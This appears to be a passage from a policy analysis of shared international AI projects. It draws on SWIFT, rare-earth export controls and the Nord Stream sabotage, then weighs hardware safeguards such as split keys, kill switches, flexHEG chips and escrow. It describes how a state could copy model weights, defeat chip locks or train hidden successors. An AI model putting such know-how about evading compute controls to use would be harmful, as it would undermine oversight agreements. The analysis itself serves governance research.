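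In 1992, SWIFT refused to hand over its records to an international body against money laundering. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, and SWIFT gave in. It was in a poor position to refuse because it kept a duplicate of its records at a data centre in Virginia. Earlier cases suggested that mirrored sites would make a shared AI project harder to seize, but SWIFT's experience shows that each additional site can also give another government legal access.

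In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions relied on SWIFT. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT itself if it kept serving Iranian institutions. The following month the European Union banned SWIFT from serving targeted Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Getting them reconnected became one of Iran's main aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, so the cut-off gave Western governments bargaining power.

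When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the EU opposed cutting Iran off from SWIFT again. SWIFT removed important Iranian institutions anyway, under threat of American sanctions. The cooperative's owners and European hosts could not protect its users from the US government, which neither owned nor hosted it. European politicians began to discuss building their own payment channels.

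With the internet, by contrast, the United States used its position to collect information but mostly did not cut other countries off, partly because American governments had promoted an open internet and believed that American companies benefited from it. Farrell and Newman's account suggests that such restraint depends on domestic laws and habits, which can change. The US government has already cut off foreign users of AI models once, for 18 days in June 2026.

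### China's rare-earth controls

China controls a more physical hub, refining about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines. Applicants also had to explain who would use the metals and how, so the licences gave Beijing information about foreign supply chains as well as the power to interrupt them.

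In October 2025 China announced much wider rules, covering five more metals and some foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would decide case by case on exports for the most advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences. The United States suspended its tariff threat and the ownership rule that had affected Nexperia.

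Each side made concessions because the other could hurt it, which gives some support to the idea that mutual dependence restrains rivals, at least in a trade dispute. But both have also tried to become less dependent. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the American rare-earth company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes the other expect less trade. If both succeed in replacing what they now buy from each other, both will have less to lose from a conflict.

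### Pressure through Nord Stream

The Nord Stream pipelines under the Baltic Sea show that a controlling owner can use shared infrastructure to pressure its partners, and that someone who owns none of it can destroy it.

The Russian state company Gazprom owned 51% of Nord Stream 1, and German, Dutch and French companies owned the rest. Gazprom alone owned Nord Stream 2, although five European companies helped to finance it. The first pipeline was therefore the only one with full joint ownership, and the only one that ever delivered gas.

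Gazprom cut deliveries through Nord Stream 1 in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and stopped them at the end of August. It blamed equipment faults and Western sanctions, while European governments accused it of blackmail. European shareholders owned 49% of the pipeline but did not control the gas that entered it. A larger share would not have helped them much, since the gas fields and the compressors that fed the pipeline were in Russia.

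Gazprom's own stake in the pipeline did not stop it from cutting off the gas either. The pipeline lost its value when the gas stopped, but gas prices had risen so far that Russia could, for a time, sell less and still earn a great deal. Germany had used its own control before the invasion by suspending the approval process for Nord Stream 2. Each side blocked a pipeline when the conflict over Ukraine mattered more to it than the gas.

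### Sabotage by someone without a stake

On 26 September 2022, explosions near the Danish island of Bornholm destroyed three of the four strings of pipe in the two Nord Stream pipelines, which had cost well over €15 billion to build. No gas was being delivered at the time. German prosecutors allege that a small group used forged documents, sailed from Rostock in a rented yacht, and set off at least four bombs of 14 to 27 kilograms each, according to Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026).

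The first trial over the Nord Stream sabotage opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, faces charges that include causing an explosion and being an accomplice to war crimes by attacking civilian infrastructure. Prosecutors accuse him of leading a team of divers, an explosives expert and a boat captain, according to AFP's *Ukraine ex-military officer stands trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026).

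A lawyer for the man accused of sabotaging the Nord Stream pipelines told the court that Russia had used them as a weapon of political and economic pressure (AFP, *Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'*, 2026). The defence also argues that destroying them may not have been a crime (The Irish Times, *Nord Stream pipeline sabotage may not have been a crime, say accused's lawyers*, 2026).

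Germany has had trouble bringing other suspects to court. German media reported in 2025 that there were arrest warrants for six Ukrainians. One of them, Volodymyr Zhuravlov, is a trained diver who prosecutors say helped plant the explosives (Associated Press, *Croatian court approves extradition of Nord Stream blast suspect to Germany*, 2026). A Polish court refused to hand him over. A Croatian court approved his extradition in September 2026, but on 23 November an appeal court cancelled the decision and told the lower court to get more information from Germany (NV, *Croatian court cancels extradition of Ukrainian Zhuravlov, wanted by Germany over Nord Stream blasts*).

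The Hamburg trial could run until June 2027, and the judges had held nearly a third of the planned hearings by early December (Izvestia, *Следствие подвели*, 2026). President Zelensky denies that Ukraine was involved, and Russia blames the United States and Britain. Denmark and Sweden closed their investigations in 2024 without charging anyone.

If the prosecutors are right, the attackers wanted to end the gas deliveries for good and deprive Russia of money for its war. Ukraine was already under attack, so the attack on the pipelines would not have been preventive in the sense used here. But it shows why a stake held by Russia and Germany could not protect the pipelines from a third party. Ukraine had no stake in Nord Stream to lose, and the pipelines had cost it transit fees by carrying gas under the Baltic instead of through Ukraine.

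The slow investigation also matters when the attacker does hold a stake, because a partner can confiscate that stake only if it knows who attacked. The large hostage in the earlier table deterred an attack because its owner was 90% likely to lose it afterwards. If hiding its role cut that chance to 40%, the attacker's expected penalty would fall from 32 to 12, too little to deter the attack. Sabotage of a data centre or a training run might be even harder to trace than a bomb, since engineers would first have to rule out an ordinary fault.

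One of Nord Stream 2's two pipelines survived the explosions. Russia offered to send gas through it, but Germany refused. Spare capacity can keep shared infrastructure working after physical damage, but only if the owners still want to use it together.

### A shared AI hub as a weapon and as a target

A shared AI project would become a hub if its partners relied on models that run on computers in one country. The host could then see what the other country's ministries, companies and scientists asked the models, unless technical protections prevented it. The host could also cut them off within minutes, whereas Gazprom took months to cut off its gas customers, using turbine problems as an excuse.

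| Where the partner's model runs | Can the host watch the partner? | Can the host cut it off? | What would an attack on one site destroy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On computers in the host state | Yes | Yes, at once | Possibly the whole service |
| On computers in both states, run jointly | Each can watch its own site | Only partly | Part of the service |
| On the partner's own computers | No | Only from later models and new chips | One party's capacity |

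A host is most tempted to cut off its partner when the host can find a substitute and the partner cannot. A laggard that had closed its own frontier project in return for access would be such a partner, and Copeland's theory suggests that it might attack merely because it expected to be cut off. The danger would be lower if the laggard kept enough chips and staff to resume its own work. But Martin and colleagues' results suggest that a partner that can manage alone also loses less by fighting.

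If the laggard did depend on the hub, it would at least have a reason not to bomb it while its access lasted, but states outside the arrangement would not. A joint American and Chinese laboratory might make Russia or India more afraid of both governments, even if it made those two less afraid of each other. Under the figures used for the first inequality, giving such a state 1% of the profits would lower the confidence it needs in the project's owners only from 80% to 79%. Halving its loss from domination would lower that threshold far more.

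Small payments to many countries would therefore do little to protect a shared hub from sabotage. Outsiders would be less likely to attack if the project left them able to defend themselves, or if its computers were spread over so many sites that destroying one would achieve little. Spreading out the computers would also involve more host governments, each of which could inspect or shut down those on its territory.

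## Technical ways to stop one party seizing a joint AI system

When a joint AI project is spread over several countries, each host controls the machines on its own soil. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed devices to limit what a host could do with those machines, so that a partner's stake would depend less on the host's goodwill. A host that wanted to break the agreement could copy the model weights, seize a data centre, train a successor elsewhere, or use the shared AI to invent weapons that work without the AI.

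### Splitting the key

Weights are easiest to protect in storage. The partners can encrypt them with a short secret key and divide the key so that no government holds it alone. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to split a secret into n pieces so that any k of them are enough to rebuild it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

The method works because two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and k points a curve of degree k − 1. Suppose three governments want to share the number 7 so that any two can recover it. They take a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and each receives a different point on it, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two governments can draw the line and read off the 7. A government with only (1, 10) learns nothing, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very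 large whole numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, which keeps every possible secret equally likely to anyone with too few points.

MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, would divide the encrypted weights among the nine founding members and let them decrypt the model only if two-thirds agreed. He adds the condition "if technically feasible". Requiring six founders out of nine takes a curve of degree 5:

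q(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The five coefficients are random, and founder number i receives the value q(i). Any of the 84 possible groups of six founders could rebuild the key. The United States belongs to 56 of these groups, and the other 28 could unlock the model without it, even though it holds 52% of the votes. The five English-speaking founders would be one piece short of rebuilding the key. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could together block its recovery by withholding their four pieces, the minimum needed. The founders could lose three pieces and still recover the key, but losing a fourth would lock the model permanently.

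If only the United States and China shared the project, using the model would have to require both countries' pieces. Either government could then make the model unusable by deleting its own piece.

### The machines that run the model

A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a working project would run its model all day. During that time the divided key gives no protection, because the host could read the weights from the machine's memory.

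Some processors keep data encrypted in memory, mainly so that companies can rent computers without trusting the owner. But a host state can open the machines and attach its own equipment. After researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extended such an attack to recent server processors, Intel (2025) repeated that it treats such physical attacks as out of scope.

Placing data centres in several countries limits what a host can gain by seizing the ones on its territory. If Washington seized the half of the computers that MacAskill's plan places in the United States, a training run with three months left would take about six months to finish, and the partners would still have the other half. But every site that runs the model needs the weights in its memory, so each additional site is another place where someone could copy them. A partner that feared theft more than seizure would therefore want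 fewer sites.

### Shutdown switches

Under MacAskill's plan, the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to the data centres' kill switches. Bostrom mentions a related arrangement in which a set number of parties could jointly disable critical AI hardware remotely.

The number of parties required to vote for a shutdown matters a great deal. Suppose each of the eight other founders is 70% likely to vote for one after an American seizure. Suppose also that each of the nine founders has a 5% chance every year of voting for one without good reason, and that they all decide independently.

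| Founders needed for a shutdown | Chance of a shutdown after a seizure | Chance of an unjustified shutdown each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.06% |
| 6 | 55% | Under 0.001% |

Requiring four looks best on these figures, but in reality the founders would influence one another. An American threat that frightened one ally might frighten the rest, and the same false report could mislead them all.

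Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to work are safer than chips that wait for a shutdown signal, which the host could block by cutting the cable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" on each chip, and notes that such hardware could require the consent of several parties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that each block would count down an allowance and disable the part of the chip it controls when the allowance ran out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100 chip.

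The host could still use a seized data centre until its last permission expired. If AI were doing most of the research and a month's lead were worth 30 percentage points, as in the earlier illustration, the host could gain up to 30 points under monthly permissions and up to about 7 under weekly ones.

Shorter permissions also let whoever controls the switch coerce others more quickly. If American hospitals and power companies ran on chips that needed Chinese approval, Beijing could withhold it until Washington gave way in a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think some of this leverage is useful. They suggest that rival blocs could each be able to disable much of the other's AI computing, so that the bloc that was behind could bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. They compare this to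 a less explosive version of MAIM, the standoff based on threats of sabotage. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give anyone that much power over them, and considers this a bigger obstacle than the engineering.

A government could also use the switch to start a war, stopping its rival's chips minutes before firing missiles. A rival that expected this would have a reason to use its own switch first. Switches could also make preventive attack more tempting because they destroy so little. Under Powell's condition, if a shutdown could settle the contest while destroying only 2% of what is in dispute, a jump of just over 2 percentage points in a rival's chance of victory would be enough to make it worthwhile, compared with 25 points for a war that destroyed a fifth. A shutdown would rarely settle everything, but it could make the losses from an attack look small.

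Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips could always allow some basic uses, such as running models that the partners had already approved as safe. A shutdown would then stop new training without closing hospitals that rely on those models. However, the exemption would also let a host that seized a data centre keep using the current model.

### Chips that enforce an agreement

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure beside a "guarantee processor" that could monitor everything entering and leaving the chip. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor could measure how much computing went into a model, encrypt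 the weights so that they worked only on approved chips, and block tasks that broke agreed rules. Changing the rules could require signatures from several governments.

Cryptography could in theory verify some of the same claims without new hardware. The think tank IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* says such methods are still "egregiously expensive" for AI.

Aarne and Petrie list several ways to use these chips to preserve a balance of power. A limit on training compute would be fairly easy to enforce, but developers would keep finding ways to do more with the same amount of compute, and a state with more computers could use AI to find them faster. A limit on what models can do would be more direct, but it would need tests that a determined government could not cheat. The partners could also require each other's consent for large training runs, or put all frontier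 development into a joint project and use the chips to check that nobody was competing with it.

A sealed copy is probably the most useful option for a shared stake. The leader would send its model to flexHEG chips in the laggard's territory, where the laggard could run it privately and the leader could not take it back. The laggard could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. This would ease both fears about the joint laboratory: that the host would shut its partner out, and that the partner would leave with the weights. But the laggard could not build on a sealed copy, so it would need new copies as the leader's models improved.

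Neither government would trust chips that the other had made alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart about one finished device in a thousand. They would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single altered device, and one might be enough to leak a powerful model.

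States that can make chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the locks. Worse, one state could secretly learn to defeat the locks, then refuse to sign the update that would repair them. Its rivals would remain bound by rules it no longer obeyed. Aarne and Petrie therefore think chips that only report violations would probably support a more stable agreement than chips that block them, because a state that saw its partner cheating could abandon the limits at once. That brings back the need for a credible response, which the hardware was supposed to reduce.

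In their simple model, an agreement is stable if racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, the first state to break the agreement has no more than a 75% chance of winning, and winning is worth no more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If a state instead values winning at three times the existing balance, and defeat and catastrophe at zero, breaking the agreement is worth about twice as much as keeping it (0.9 × 0.75 × 3 ≈ 2). A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage might well see its choice that way.

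The hardware was still far from ready in late 2026. In April, Ansari classed flexHEG and built-in off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, and rated multi-government approval of training runs as speculative. Ansari cites an estimate that related on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. On that estimate, if serious work began at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and colleagues themselves expect that strong physical security could take several years, and that early versions may have to compromise on it.

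In November 2026, American legislators were still debating a much simpler measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require some means of detecting whether exported AI chips had been smuggled, such as location signals or inspections. Nvidia's trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The version that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the rules (Laiba Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Location checks, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses as a way to enforce export controls, would show where a chip was but not what it was computing.

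### Escrow, active shields and automatic degradation

Patell and Guest describe three other devices that would punish or prevent an attack by the leader, no matter who controlled the model. They consider all three speculative.

Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would place something valuable with a third party and lose it if it attacked a rival. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, Washington could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips, which could stay indefinitely in a country the United States did not control while Americans used them remotely. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but if the holder could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, Washington would have to strike the holder and the rival at the same time.

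A deposit that looks huge today may look small to a state with advanced AI. A trillion dollars is about 3% of a $30 trillion economy but 0.3% of one ten times larger. Chips have the same problem. If the United States kept a fifth of its AI chips abroad and then doubled its total stock every year without adding to the deposit, the share abroad would fall to 2.5% after three years. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. But the leading state would have to keep adding to its deposit after it became strong enough to refuse, and probably no collection of artefacts would be worth as much to a government as dominating its rivals.

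Active shields are weapons with locks that let them fire only after someone has attacked their owner. A rival would need to confirm that the locks worked and that the owner did not have enough unlocked weapons to attack anyway. The locks would also have to detect an attack reliably, even if the owner faked one to unlock its weapons or an enemy disguised a real one to keep them locked. A geographical limit, which disables a missile over a rival's territory, would be easier to build because it depends only on the missile's location.

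If a state struck first, automatic degradation would lock or destroy some of its own assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. After a formal complaint, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. An automatic system would not depend on other governments to carry out the penalty, but it could act on a false alarm. Allowing someone to override it would reduce that danger but could also let an aggressor escape punishment.

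### Hidden successors and new weapons

| Device | Copying the weights | Seizing the building | Training a successor elsewhere | Inventing weapons that no longer need the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split key | Stops it only in storage | Protects stored weights | No effect | No effect |
| Data centres in several countries | Makes it easier | Limits the gain | No effect | No effect |
| Shutdown switch | No effect once the copy is on other chips | Stops use when permission expires | Works only on chips with the switch | No effect on finished designs |
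| FlexHEG | Stops it unless one device fails | Stops use if the enclosure holds | Works only on flexHEG chips | Little effect |
| Escrow | Deters it only if the terms cover it | Deters it only if the terms cover it | Deters it only if the terms cover it | May deter their use |
| Active shields | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits only weapons with the locks |
| Automatic degradation | No effect unless it is a trigger | No effect unless it is a trigger | No effect unless it is a trigger | May deter their use |

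Inspectors can cut the power only to buildings they know about, so a government could train a successor to the joint system on chips hidden from its partners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips had no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

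A hidden site of that size would be too slow to train a frontier model from scratch. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 of them would need about eight years to reach the 10²⁷ operations at which MacAskill's treaty requires approval. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold, the chips would need less than ten months. A government that had copied the joint model's weights could start from those and might need far less time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computing needed for dangerous AI falls, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

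The devices that control the AI cannot take back what a government has already learned from it. The United States could use the joint model to design a missile defence, save the plans and then let the chips' permissions expire. Petrie and colleagues accept that a chip cannot detect what people will do with its output. For example, it cannot detect whether someone using a model to find software flaws intends to repair or exploit them. Patell and Guest add that an AI restricted enough to avoid helping with any such weapon would also have to refuse to help with a lot of useful science.

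Aarne and Petrie consider a narrower promise, in which the leader would agree only not to develop technology that undermined other states' nuclear deterrents. Partners could list some of that technology in advance, such as advanced missile defences, but checking for unforeseen inventions would mean monitoring the leader's entire research system. By the time such an invention appeared, the laggard might be too weak to renegotiate. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect laggards to press for a balance of power while they still have leverage. A laggard with its own copy of the model could at least search for the same inventions and for defences against them, but it would also need computers to run the model and factories to build what it found.
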